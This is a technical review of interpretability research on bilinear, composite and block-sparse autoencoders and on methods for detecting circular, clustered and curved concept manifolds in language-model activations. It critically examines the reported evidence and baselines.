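Combining two atoms produces curved boundaries. For perpendicular w₁ and w₂, the sum (w₁ᵀx)² + (w₂ᵀx)² is constant on circles in their plane, and unequal positive weights turn the circles into ellipses. The latent fires outside the chosen ellipse. The difference (w₁ᵀx)² − (w₂ᵀx)² is constant on hyperbolas and large when x has a large component along w₁ and a small one along w₂.

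Dooms and colleagues interpret the difference as a detector for "w₁ and not w₂", which fits. They interpret the sum as a detector for "w₁ and w₂", but it behaves more like "or", since a point at 1.1 along w₁ and 0 along w₂ passes a threshold of 1.

A rank-2 latent in a 1,024-dimensional space depends on only two directions. Its surfaces are therefore cylinders with an ellipse or hyperbola as cross-section, and they can be closed only within the two-dimensional subspace.

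These surfaces are all centred on the origin, because a latent has the same value at x and −x. Strictly, this excludes rings centred elsewhere and paraboloids, which Dooms and colleagues list among the possible shapes. A component that is nearly constant across activations would remove the restriction. If x₃ is always close to 1, then (x₁ − ax₃)² + x₂² is a rank-2 latent that is constant on circles centred at x₁ = a, and x₁² − x₂x₃ is constant on parabolas.

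### Reading the axes from the weights

The list of hidden units behind a composite latent does not directly show its shape, since their directions can overlap. The *eigendecomposition* does. Any symmetric matrix can be written as

W = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λ_dv_dv_dᵀ

where the *eigenvectors* vⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors and the *eigenvalues* λⱼ are ordinary numbers, positive, negative or zero. The latent's value becomes

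z = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + … + λ_d(v_dᵀx)²

with no cross terms. If all nonzero eigenvalues are positive, the surface z = τ is an ellipsoid in the space of their eigenvectors, and it reaches a distance of √(τ/λⱼ) along vⱼ. Eigenvalues of both signs give a hyperboloid. As Pearce and colleagues note, keeping the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best approximation of W at any chosen rank.

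Two atoms with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866) are 60° apart. The sum of their outer products, w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The first eigenvector lies at 30°, midway between the atoms, and the second is perpendicular to it. The ellipse is longest along the second eigenvector, where the latent grows most slowly, and neither axis lines up with an atom.

The decomposition also shows that the trained "atomic" latents are less constrained than the atomic hypothesis requires. The code learns l and r separately, and for unit vectors with dot product c, the symmetric part of lrᵀ has the eigenvalues (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2. One of these vanishes only when l and r lie on the same line. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the general case is a small composite. In the experiments, "atomic" therefore means that each latent has one hidden unit, and such a latent may have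 rank 2.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a small bilinear image classifier that had learned a known rule: answer "true" if a handwritten digit resembled a target image or its negative. Decomposing the weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. The squared projection suits this rule well because it treats an image and its negative alike. This is good evidence that eigenvectors can expose a quadratic rule where one exists, though for a language model's activations there is no known rule to check against.

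Composite latents are useful for comparing seeds because they can recur even when none of their atoms does. Different atoms can add up to the same W; with equal weights, for example, atoms at 0° and 90° give the same matrix as atoms at 45° and 135°, the identity within their plane. Because the eigenvalues are equal in this case, any perpendicular pair in the plane can serve as eigenvectors, so two plots of the same latent may be rotated or mirrored relative to each other.

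Dooms and colleagues built an online viewer that uses this decomposition. For each of the 8,192 latents of a composite autoencoder, the viewer takes as axes the three eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, which depend only on the weights. It then plots each activation x from text at the coordinates v₁ᵀx, v₂ᵀx and v₃ᵀx.

Two numbers indicate how much such a plot leaves out. The *effective rank* estimates how many eigenvalues matter:

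effective rank = (Σⱼ|λⱼ|)² / Σⱼλⱼ²

Eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2, as do 1 and −1, while 3 and 1 give 1.6. The viewer's other number, "captured", is the share of Σⱼ|λⱼ| that belongs to the three plotted axes. A latent can have a modest effective rank despite a long tail of small eigenvalues. For example, one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 give an effective rank of about 4, but the three axes capture only 51%.

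Both numbers describe the weights, not the data. If a latent has two equal eigenvalues but the activations hardly vary along the second eigenvector, its effective rank is 2 even though the plot shows a line.

### A circle, worked through

Let W = diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0), the matrix with two ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

z = xᵀWx = x₁² + x₂²

which is the squared distance from the origin within the first two coordinates. In the idealised weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78). The latent gives 1 for Monday, 0.39 + 0.61 = 1 for Tuesday, and 1 for the other five days. It can separate weekdays from words that lie near the origin of this plane, but its value does not depend on the day.

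The latent's two eigenvectors define a plane. Finding the day requires projecting the activation x onto that plane and measuring the angle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines *subspace capture* as a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructing every point of a manifold. Dooms and colleagues argue that one composite of rank r achieves this for any manifold within its r dimensions, so a circle needs rank 2 and a sphere rank 3, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs r separate atoms. But those r atoms have r coefficients, which together record the position. A composite has only one value, so it covers the subspace without meeting the definition's reconstruction condition.

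Scaled to length one, W is diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2. On the unit circle, the latent then contributes ½ to each of the first two diagonal entries of X̂ at every angle θ, leaving a squared error of half of ‖X‖². Two more latents, one proportional to x₁² − x₂² and the other to x₁x₂, remove the remaining error. Their values vary as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, so opposite points on the circle still give identical values. The seven weekdays stay distinct because no two are exactly opposite, but on a ring of twelve months January would coincide with July unless some other component of the activation distinguished them.

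The matrix W also does not determine how the points are arranged in its plane. Points that fill a disc evenly in all directions give the same best single latent as points on the circle, because both arrangements are unchanged by rotation. The values of z would distinguish them, since z is constant on the circle and ranges upwards from zero on the disc.

Two tight clusters at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are harder to rule out because they also give z = 1 throughout, as the circle does, and this W reconstructs them as well as any other single latent can. An autoencoder with spare latents would reconstruct them better by giving each cluster its own latent, so this ambiguity won't always arise.

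Plotting the activations resolves most of these ambiguities, as long as the choice of points does not create a new one. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) argued that any visible structure must exist in the original activations because the plot is a linear slice through them. This is true of the points' positions, but selecting which points to plot can also create structure. They plotted the 64,000 most strongly activating inputs out of 256,000. Keeping the quarter of points with the highest x₁² + x₂² from a round, structureless normal cloud would leave a ring with an empty centre 1.7 standard deviations in radius.

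Dooms and Gauderis warn of an "illusory gap" in one of their own plots. The 2026 viewer softens the cutoff but still favours strong activations, using sampling weights that grow with the fourth power of activation strength to keep the dense central cluster from hiding the rest. A ring would be convincing only if it still appeared in a plot of points sampled without these weights.

### The mixed autoencoder and its search for clusters

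Composite latents replaced a more laborious procedure. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis trained a *mixed autoencoder*, which first computes 16,384 latents of one hidden unit each and then passes them through a matrix D with only 2,048 rows. With B for the matrix of unrolled atoms, the reconstruction is

X̂ = BᵀDᵀDBX

Dooms and Gauderis compare this to "Toy Models of Superposition", where a network also has to fit many concepts into fewer dimensions. When latents have to share the bottleneck, they overlap in D. The entry of DᵀD in row i and column j measures the overlap between latents i and j. A group of latents with large mutual overlaps may span a manifold.

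DᵀD is a better place to look for groups than the rows of D, because rotating the rows into one another changes D but not DᵀD or the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty does not fix the rotation, since Dooms and Gauderis applied it to the latents before the bottleneck. DᵀD still depends on which latents the run has learned.

The search has four steps:

1. Raise every entry in a row of DᵀD to the fourth power, which makes small overlaps negligible.
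2. Compute the Hoyer density of the result, which is high if several entries are of similar size.
3. For a promising row, take the ten largest entries and add the corresponding latents, with weights, into one composite.
4. Compute the eigendecomposition of that composite and project activations onto its top three eigenvectors.

For example, the row (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) has a density of 0.63 after step 1, while (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has a density of 0.02. The first row suggests a group of three latents. Without the fourth power, which shrinks each 0.3 to 0.008, the second would suggest a group of four.

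The search was necessary because D was not constrained to be sparse, so every mixture could draw on every latent. In the 2026 version, the matrix C takes D's place, with 99.9% of its entries set to zero, so each row is already a short list of hidden units. The grouping is therefore learned during training and no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of ten entries afterwards. The 0.1% limit is also arbitrary, and Dooms and colleagues say they did not sweep across such constraints to find which is easiest to interpret.

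### Are quadratic latents sparse by nature?

Dooms and colleagues also claim an advantage that would hold before any penalty or training. Their Theorem 1, the "exponential receptive field gap", compares an atomic latent with a linear one that has the same direction w. If w has length one and x is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions, then for any fixed τ between 0 and 1,

P((wᵀx)² > τ) / P(wᵀx > τ) = Θ(e^(−dτ(1−τ)/2))

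where Θ means "equal up to constant factors as d grows". For τ = ½ and d = 1,024 they put the ratio at about 10⁻⁵⁶, and conclude that quadratic latents have "intrinsic activation sparsity".

The comparison applies the same threshold to wᵀx and (wᵀx)², which are on different scales. On the unit sphere, (wᵀx)² > ½ requires |wᵀx| > 0.71, whereas the linear latent only requires wᵀx > 0.5. For a quadratic threshold τ, the matching linear threshold is √τ. The linear latent then fires when wᵀx > √τ, and the quadratic one when wᵀx > √τ or wᵀx < −√τ. By symmetry, the quadratic latent fires exactly twice as often in every dimension.

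The gap can reverse without any change to the latents. If the activations have length 10 and τ is 5, the quadratic latent fires when |wᵀx| > 2.24 and the linear one fires when wᵀx > 5, so the quadratic latent fires far more often. A theorem about the geometry of the two receptive fields should not depend on the units of measurement.

The stated rate is also incorrect, because the proof replaces wᵀx with a normal variable, which is accurate for typical values but not this far out in the tail. In 1,024 dimensions wᵀx has a standard deviation of 1/32, so the two thresholds lie 16 and 22.6 standard deviations from zero. Under the exact distribution on the sphere, the ratio shrinks like (1 + τ)^(−d/2), which gives about 10⁻⁹⁰ for the same example. This correction makes the gap larger, but under the theorem's assumptions no realistic sample of text would contain either event.

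Those assumptions do not describe a language model either. On a uniform sphere, all directions are equivalent and there is no structure to find. But Bhalla and colleagues plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as age, temperature and colour, and found curved, low-dimensional arrangements. Training also fits w to the data, so w is not random relative to the activations.

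The Hoyer density allows a fairer comparison because it does not depend on scale or on a threshold. If wᵀx is normally distributed, which it nearly is for typical points on a high-dimensional sphere, its square has a density of 0.58. Applying a ReLU instead gives 0.56, so the ordinary latent is slightly sparser. A product of two independent projections, which is closer to what the trained hidden units compute, gives 0.64. Dooms and Gauderis measured an average density of about 0.6 without a penalty, which is roughly what structureless noise would produce.

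## What bilinear autoencoders have found in language models

If activations were normally distributed noise centred on the origin, every latent with one hidden unit would have a density of about 0.6 whatever its weights, and no penalty could push the average far below that. On layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, Dooms and Gauderis reduced the average density to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. The activations must therefore have directions along which a few tokens lie far from the rest. These directions need not represent anything deep, since a direction that picks out a single word would also fit this description.

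Reducing the density below 0.2 raised the error. Even at the strongest penalty, about 2% of the basic autoencoder's latents fired on a large share of tokens.

### Fifty candidates inspected by hand

Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 of the composites found by their search through the mixed autoencoder. This took roughly an hour, including the numerical filtering. Most plots showed a large cloud of near-zero activations with one or a few directions sticking out. Roughly half also showed some nonlinear structure.

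The search had already favoured groups of interacting latents, and the paper gives no rule for what counts as nonlinear, so that half is not an estimate of how common manifolds are in the network. Even for a random sample of 50, a result of one half would fit a true share from 36% to 64%.

Dooms and Gauderis published the four plots they found most interesting. In one, uses of the word "new" form a triangle, and in another, the first digits of years form a circle. The other two, for subordinating conjunctions and verb negation, suggest ordinary linear concepts. The triangle and circle both sit away from the origin. A latent with three eigenvectors can still fit such a circle, using a cone that has its tip at the origin and passes through the circle.

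The method also produced latents that looked interpretable on two older models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with reconstruction errors about 20% higher.

### Does combining atoms improve reconstruction?

Dooms and colleagues trained atomic, composite and quadratic autoencoders on every second layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using web text from FineWeb. The quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. The same order held on selected layers of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Llama's activations have 2,048 entries, which made the lifted space about four times as large as for Qwen. The autoencoders did not grow to match, so errors on Llama were much higher for every method.

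The order alone is little evidence about manifolds, because the three hypotheses are nested and loosening the restriction cannot worsen the best achievable loss. The looser versions also have more weights. An unrestricted mixing matrix adds 134 million to the 34 million in L and R. The atomic version may also have had fewer directions. The listed settings are 8,192 latents and 16,384 hidden units, but the atomic version's identity mixing matrix requires those two numbers to be equal, and the paper does not specify which one changed.

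More surprisingly, in the October experiments the mixed autoencoder reconstructed better than the basic version in all but the first few layers, even though it passes everything through 2,048 combined latents and the basic version has 16,384 separate ones. Dooms and Gauderis conclude that latents are better described as composites than independently. They speculate that composite structure may not have formed yet in the early layers.

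At least part of the gain may come from the mixing matrix correcting for overlaps between atoms, rather than from capturing concepts that lie on manifolds. Without a mixing matrix, overlapping atoms count the same products twice. In the earlier example with x = (0.6, 0.8), three overlapping atoms left an error of 0.4804. A suitable mixing matrix cancels the overlaps and brings the error to zero with the same three atoms, even though no concept in that example lies on a manifold. Giving the atomic autoencoder an untied decoder could separate the two explanations, because the decoder could also correct for overlaps while each latent still detected a single atom. Dooms and Gauderis found that untying made a negligible difference, which counts against the overlap explanation, but they do not report the result layer by layer or for the 2026 atomic version.

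Dooms and colleagues also conclude from the gap between composite and quadratic latents that semantic manifolds extend into many more directions than their dimension requires. The gap is compatible with that, but wide latents could also reduce the error by capturing variation unrelated to any concept.

If activations had no structure and were spread evenly over a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, 8,192 latents could recover only about 1.7% of the squared size of X, leaving an error of 0.98. With 65,536 latents, the error would still be about 0.87. Dooms and Gauderis's autoencoders had lower error than a random baseline of this kind at every size they tried, up to 65,536 latents. Their longest run, a larger mixed autoencoder trained on 256 million tokens, reached an error of 0.14. The autoencoders therefore use regularities in the activations, but they would also beat the baseline if the activations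 merely varied more along some directions than others.

### How many dimensions a latent uses

In layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, five eigenvectors capture most of the spectrum for most composite latents. Many need only one, and some need more than five. By contrast, most quadratic latents have full or nearly full rank.

Dooms and colleagues infer that low-dimensional latents do not emerge unless training requires them. That seems right, but it makes the composite result harder to interpret, because the limit on C itself produces some of the low rank. A composite has about 16 hidden units on average, and each unit can contribute two dimensions, so an average latent could use up to 32. Five is well below that. But the optimizer distributes hidden units unevenly, and a latent that received only two cannot exceed four dimensions, regardless of the network's activations.

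To settle how much of the low rank comes from the data, one could train the same composite autoencoder on random activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, then compare the two sets of eigenvalues. If the random activations gave equally low ranks, the low ranks in the histogram would be a property of the autoencoder rather than of Qwen. The paper does not report such a control, and its tests on Gemma and Llama cover only the reconstruction error.

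### Four patterns among the latents

From the plots in their online viewer, Dooms and colleagues describe four recurring patterns, with examples identified by the latent's number.

The simplest is the *cone*, in which the activations spread along a line or a narrow cone. Latent 6885, which responds to specific years, is an example. Plots of cones often contain several directions at oblique angles, which suggests that unrelated concepts share one latent.

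In a *cluster*, the points form separate groups without a linear order. Latent 1972 responds to references to the USA, and its points form a small group around each token in "U.S.". Dooms and colleagues point out that a set of linear atoms could cover all these points but would lose the grouping. Much of a shape like this can come from the tokens themselves. If each token has its own position, a latent that covers several tokens will show several clusters even when the network represents no finer distinction.

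*Interpolation* means that one concept extends smoothly between others. For example, latent 2753 places "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. The positions in between may have no meaning in the network, and Gupta and colleagues found that those between the weekdays had none.

The last pattern, the *subset*, uses the sign of the latent. Latent 3021 separates uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place, with positive values for one group and negative values for the other. Its matrix must therefore have eigenvalues of both signs. Qwen processes text from left to right, so its activations at "in" don't depend on the next word, and the latent can only reflect what the earlier text makes likely.

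The paper does not report how often each pattern occurs or define the boundaries between them. The same subject can also have different shapes in different plots. Years appear as a cone in latent 6885, as a curve in slides that Dooms and colleagues presented in May 2026, and as a circle of first digits in the October paper, which used an older Qwen model.

### What the viewer shows and what it hides

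The viewer uses a composite autoencoder for layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had eight times as much training as those in the reconstruction tests. Each latent has a page with a plot along its top three eigenvectors, with each axis coloured by the sign of its eigenvalue. Next to the plot, the page shows the six text fragments with the strongest positive values and the six with the strongest negative values, each with four tokens of context on either side. It also lists the 20 latents whose subspaces overlap most with this one's, so a user can check whether a shape continues in a neighbouring latent.

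The viewer samples the plotted points from about 8 million tokens, weighted by the fourth power of activation strength, so it strongly favours distant points. If strength means the latent's value, which grows with the square of the distance from the origin, a point twice as far out is 256 times as likely to appear.

Like the cutoff in the 2025 plots, this sampling can turn a round, normally distributed cloud into a ring. For a latent with two equal eigenvalues, the sampled points would be densest about 2.8 standard deviations from the centre, and more than 100 times as dense there as at one standard deviation. When the eigenvalues are equal, the sampling does not depend on angle, so triangles, separate clusters and arcs in the viewer would have to come from the activations.

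The viewer highlights the 20 latents with the largest sums of squared eigenvalues and gives each a label of two to four words. Anthropic's model Claude wrote these labels in a single pass over the fragments with the strongest activations. Nobody has evaluated the labels, so they are best used as a guide to browsing.

### Latents that nobody picked

Both papers also show latents that were not chosen for their looks, and these are plainer. In October, Dooms and Gauderis plotted the first four latents in their dictionary:

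- One responds to "world", "global" and "international" on one side and to "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other. Dooms and Gauderis think the two groups probably share a subspace without any deeper connection.
- Another responds most strongly to a comma followed by "and", and less strongly to either token alone.
- The third is a single direction for conditional clauses, strongest on "if".
- The fourth is an off-centre direction for the phrase "at the".

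Dooms and colleagues show six latents in their 2026 paper. They describe two as primarily linear and four as more cluster-like, and none is a ring or a smooth curve. They call the six random, but they took the first ones by number, skipping two that were dense and, in their words, "uninteresting". About 10% of all latents in the viewer are dense in this sense. Choosing by number is a reasonable way to avoid favouritism, because the order of the latents has no meaning in this autoencoder, but six is a small sample. Even if smooth curves made up 39% of the dictionary, a sample of six would include none about one time in twenty.

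The slides from May 2026 give a different impression. They show words for intensity arranged in a triangle, and years and holy people and places each along a curve. These shapes are worth studying, and the method is useful because it can find them without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. But the paper's claim that multi-dimensional geometry is "highly prevalent" is better supported if it refers to latents that cover more than one direction, which include clusters and unrelated concepts in a shared subspace, than if it refers to curved manifolds, for which the evidence consists of individual examples.

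### The comparison with a TopK autoencoder

Both papers compare the bilinear autoencoders' reconstruction error with that of a TopK sparse autoencoder, which keeps 50 latents per token in the October paper and 32 in the later one. The comparison requires a common scale because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs x and a bilinear one reconstructs X = xxᵀ. The bilinear autoencoders had lower error in most layers.

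Assume that x has length one, and let q be the squared length of the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction x̂. Its ordinary error is

s = ‖x − x̂‖² = 1 − 2xᵀx̂ + q

To get an error in the lifted space, one multiplies x̂ by itself and compares the result with X:

S = ‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = 1 − 2(xᵀx̂)² + q²

The first equation gives xᵀx̂ = ½(1 + q − s), and putting this into the second gives

S = ½(1 − q)² + s(1 + q) − ½s²

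If x̂ also has length one, then q = 1 and S = 2s − ½s². For small errors, S is close to 2s, so moving to the lifted space roughly doubles the baseline's error.

Dooms and Gauderis plotted the uncorrected error and told readers to double it. Doubling slightly overstates the baseline's error, because a reconstruction that minimizes squared error is usually shorter than its target. In the ideal case, where x̂ is a projection of x, q equals 1 − s and S equals 2s − s². An error of 0.2 then becomes 0.36 instead of 0.40, and an error of 0.5 becomes 0.75 instead of 1. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by using the exact formula.

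The correction puts both errors on one scale, but the two tasks still differ because the bilinear autoencoder trains on the lifted error directly, while the baseline trains on s. The leading eigenvector of X̂, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, estimates x up to sign, so one could also test in the other direction by comparing this estimate with x̂. Neither paper reports this test.

A larger difference is how much information each code may use. The baseline describes a token with 32 or 50 numbers. The bilinear autoencoder has no cutoff, but its density implies a minimum number of active latents. A latent that is nonzero on m of n tokens has a density of at most (√m − 1)/(√n − 1). (Dooms and Gauderis give the bound as m/n, which is incorrect.) In a batch of 16,384 tokens, a latent with a density of 0.2 must therefore be nonzero on at least 4% of them. If the 16,384 latents have an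 average density of 0.2, at least 700 of them must on average be nonzero on each token, which is 14 times the baseline's higher limit of 50. This is consistent with Dooms and Gauderis's finding that a bilinear encoder with a hard TopK limit needed more than 500 active latents to compete.

The bilinear code's target is also harder to describe sparsely, because 32 active directions become 528 terms in the lifted space. But a sparse autoencoder still determines all 528 terms from only 32 numbers, so its description is far shorter. A fairer comparison would allow each method the same number of bits per token and then compare the errors.

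The short training probably also favours the bilinear autoencoder. The October baseline used the same set-up, and neither paper mentions tuning the optimizer or learning rate separately for TopK. On any one token, only the 32 or 50 active latents of a TopK autoencoder get a gradient from the reconstruction error, whereas nearly every bilinear latent does, so after 10 or 15 minutes of training the baseline may be further from convergence. The results show that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct products of activations well after very little training, but not that they would beat a well-trained sparse autoencoder with an equally compact code.

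### Tests still to be done

All of these results come from one research group and from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The group closely inspected shapes in only one layer of each of two Qwen models. The October work appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and Dooms and Gauderis describe it as "early days" on their project page. The slides of 12 May 2026 label the later paper "NeurIPS 2026", but the conference could not have accepted it by that date.

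Neither paper tests whether the network uses the reported structures. Dooms and colleagues say the most fruitful next step is causal ablation, which means removing a latent and observing how the network's output changes. They also hope a latent's geometry could make steering more reliable by keeping an edited activation on the manifold. X̂ cannot go back into the network, but the eigenvectors are directions in activation space and would suit such tests. One could remove an activation's components along the top few eigenvectors, or move the activation around a ring in their plane, and compare the effect with that of the same edit in a random subspace of the same dimension.

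## Other ways to find multi-dimensional structure

A composite latent groups directions during training. Most other methods either group the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder after training or start with a guess about how a concept should be arranged. A more recent method trains a sparse autoencoder whose directions activate in groups. These methods leave different choices to the analyst and fail in different ways.

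### Clustering latents by direction

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without searching for weekdays specifically. They start from a trained dictionary and compute the cosine similarity between its atoms, which for unit vectors is the dot product. They then group latents with similar atoms into clusters. For each cluster, they rebuild the activations from that cluster's latents alone, leave out tokens on which none of them fires, and run PCA on the result.

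Two scores then test whether the points in a plane are irreducible. The *separability index* is the mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much one reveals about the other, minimized over all rotations of the plane. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. It is high for a ring because, at every rotation, one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. It is high for two concepts that never occur together, because their points form a cross and many of them lie on one line. It is low for a ring, since no line passes near many of the points.

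Clustering latents by direction works well when they are spread around a ring. For example, latents for neighbouring days of the week are 51° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Latents for days three apart point in nearly opposite directions, but a chain of neighbours still links them. The method fails when two perpendicular latents cover the plane, because their cosine similarity is zero, as it would be for two unrelated latents.

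The scores can also mislead. If the points form a round cloud but vary widely in overall strength, a large value of one coordinate makes a large value of the other more likely at every rotation. The cloud then scores as irreducible on the separability index, even though it has no ring. Dropping the tokens on which no latent fires can add a hole in the middle, much as the cutoff does in the plots of bilinear latents.

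Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 also has a circle for weekdays and another for months, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so having a circle does not imply that a network can calculate with it.

For the interventions, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane separately rather than reusing the planes from the clustering. They ran PCA on the activations at the day or month token and used the known calendar positions to fit a map from the leading components to a circle. The causal evidence therefore concerns a plane fitted with labels, although they had first found the circles without them.

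### Starting from a hypothesis about distance

In Modell and colleagues' method, the analyst first specifies a *metric space*, which consists of the values a concept can take and a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted in the shorter direction around the year. The analyst then tests whether the activations support that choice.

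The link between the two is cosine similarity. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values, it is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² and falls as the distance grows. Any two unit vectors v and v′ satisfy ‖v − v′‖² = 2 − 2vᵀv′, and close to zero g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d². It follows that

‖v − v′‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

The length of a short step in activation space is therefore proportional to the length of the matching step in the concept. Adding up short steps gives their theorem that the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept's values. Straight-line distance in activation space may not be proportional to that length. For example, opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 3.14 apart along the circle but 2 apart in a straight line.

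To estimate path lengths, they connect each activation to its K nearest neighbours and find the shortest route through the resulting graph. They choose the smallest K that keeps the graph connected. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, with K = 10, the order along the manifold matched the calendar almost perfectly (a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99). The distances did not match, because recent years are spaced farther apart on the manifold.

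Modell and colleagues then replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Path length now had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the new scale. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the original calendar distance already gave a correlation of 0.97. For colours, the fit to a colour wheel was weaker.

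The correlation of 0.99 for years is weaker evidence than it seems. For points along a single curve, one can always make the distances match by relabelling each year with its position on the curve. A short formula is far more restrictive than an arbitrary relabelling, but Modell and colleagues introduced it after the first scale had failed on the same data. A model with a later training cutoff would provide a real test, because the stretch should move to later years.

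A single bad edge can also distort path lengths across the graph. Suppose the curve bends back so that 1920 lies near 1980. An edge between them replaces a route of sixty yearly steps with one step and shortens the routes between many other years. Modell and colleagues report that they often have to remove such *short circuits* by hand. An analyst who knows the calendar can recognise a bad edge, but removing it on that basis builds part of the hypothesis into the evidence for it.

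The method is better for testing a proposed structure than for discovering one, because it needs a plausible distance to start from, which is hard to write down for a concept such as emotion. The text embeddings matched a simple distance only after projection onto a few principal components, and the discarded components often showed clear structure too. In the test on years, the activations had first passed through the sparse autoencoder from Engels and colleagues, so any effect of that autoencoder's seed carries over to the result.

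### Why sparse autoencoders tile a manifold

A tight sparsity limit favours many atoms around a circle over two perpendicular ones, with little loss of accuracy. With only one atom active at a time, seven evenly spaced atoms can reconstruct 93.5% of the circle's squared norm, and twenty can reconstruct 99.2%.

Bhalla and colleagues contrast subspace *capture*, in which one small group of latents captures the subspace, with two forms of tiling. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own patch and few fire together. In *dilution*, several latents overlap on every patch, and the group has many more latents than the number of dimensions requires.

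They prove that low reconstruction error implies capture under two conditions. Some k atoms must span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle (k = 2), the limit is 1/3, so all atoms must be more than 70.5° apart. Atoms that tile a circle are much closer together than this. The theorem therefore assumes that the dictionary already contains the right atoms and that no atoms tile the circle.

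The proof also uses an idealised encoder that allows negative coefficients. With a ReLU, coefficients can't be negative, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, and covering a whole plane takes at least three atoms.

In a simulation, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds of eight shapes in 128 dimensions and summed four at a time. Sparse autoencoders with about four active latents came closest to capture, while larger numbers led to dilution. Even with about four, capture was only approximate, because four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average. The simulation also barely involves superposition, since the dimensions of the eight shapes imply that all 48 manifolds need about 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 128 available.

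They then trained 25 sparse autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts with known values, such as temperature, age and colour, they added latents one by one and measured how much of the manifold's variance the group explained. The share kept rising even when the number of latents was well past the manifold's number of dimensions, as expected under dilution.

This pattern is hard to interpret. With years, for example, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these latents as fragments of one manifold, but the network may represent the last digit and the decade as separate concepts. If so, the autoencoder has split the activation correctly.

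Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations in small steps between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the answer probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence that the position affects the output, but it does not establish that the points in between have a meaning of their own, because moving between any two clusters would probably shift the probabilities gradually too.

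### Grouping latents by when they fire

Latents that cover the same manifold may point in unrelated directions, but the times at which they fire should be related. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent i as sᵢ = 1 if it fires on a token and sᵢ = −1 if it does not. They then fit an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the *coupling* Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j given the states of all other latents. Suppose latents A and B each tend to fire with C but have no other connection. They will fire together more often than they would by chance, but their coupling will be zero.

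Capture should produce positive couplings, because the latents fire together. Shattering should produce negative couplings, because when a latent for one patch fires, the latents for other patches do not. Dilution should produce a mixture of both. The method searches for groups with strong couplings of either sign, then uses PCA to check whether each group's values have a few dominant dimensions.

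On Llama-3.1-8B, this search recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had specified, for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. There is less evidence that firing patterns work better than directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents that they had chosen using labels, three for each of three concepts. Cosine similarity failed to separate the concepts. The Ising couplings separated them, but so did the conditional probability that one latent fires when another does. That probability takes much less compute for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, which has 537 million pairs.

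Bhalla and colleagues suggest tiling as one reason latents change between runs. Their comparison varies the design of the autoencoder, not just the seed. The atoms aligned weakly across designs, but the latents' values on points of a known manifold aligned strongly. Some of the agreement in values is unavoidable, because all these autoencoders reconstruct the same points fairly well.

Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping after training to be an unreliable workaround, and they call for autoencoders that treat geometric objects as basic units. Dooms and colleagues present composite latents as a response to that call.

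### Sparse autoencoders with blocks of directions

Another answer comes from the AI company Goodfire, where many of the authors of the tiling study work. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each single direction with a block of b directions. Their *block-sparse featurizer* processes an activation in three steps:

1. The encoder computes b numbers for each of G blocks. The numbers for block g form a short vector z_g.
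2. The k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖ stay active, and all others become zero.
3. The decoder adds up the active blocks: x̂ = D₁ᵀz₁ + D₂ᵀz₂ + … + D_Gᵀz_G, where the b rows of D_g are the block's directions.

Suppose the encoder gives the blocks (3, 4), (0, 4.5) and (2, 2), and only one may stay active. The first block is the longest, with length 5, so the method keeps both of its numbers. An ordinary TopK limit of two numbers would keep the 4 and the 4.5 but drop the 3, which loses the position within the first block. The method has no ReLU because a block needs negative numbers to reach every part of its subspace.

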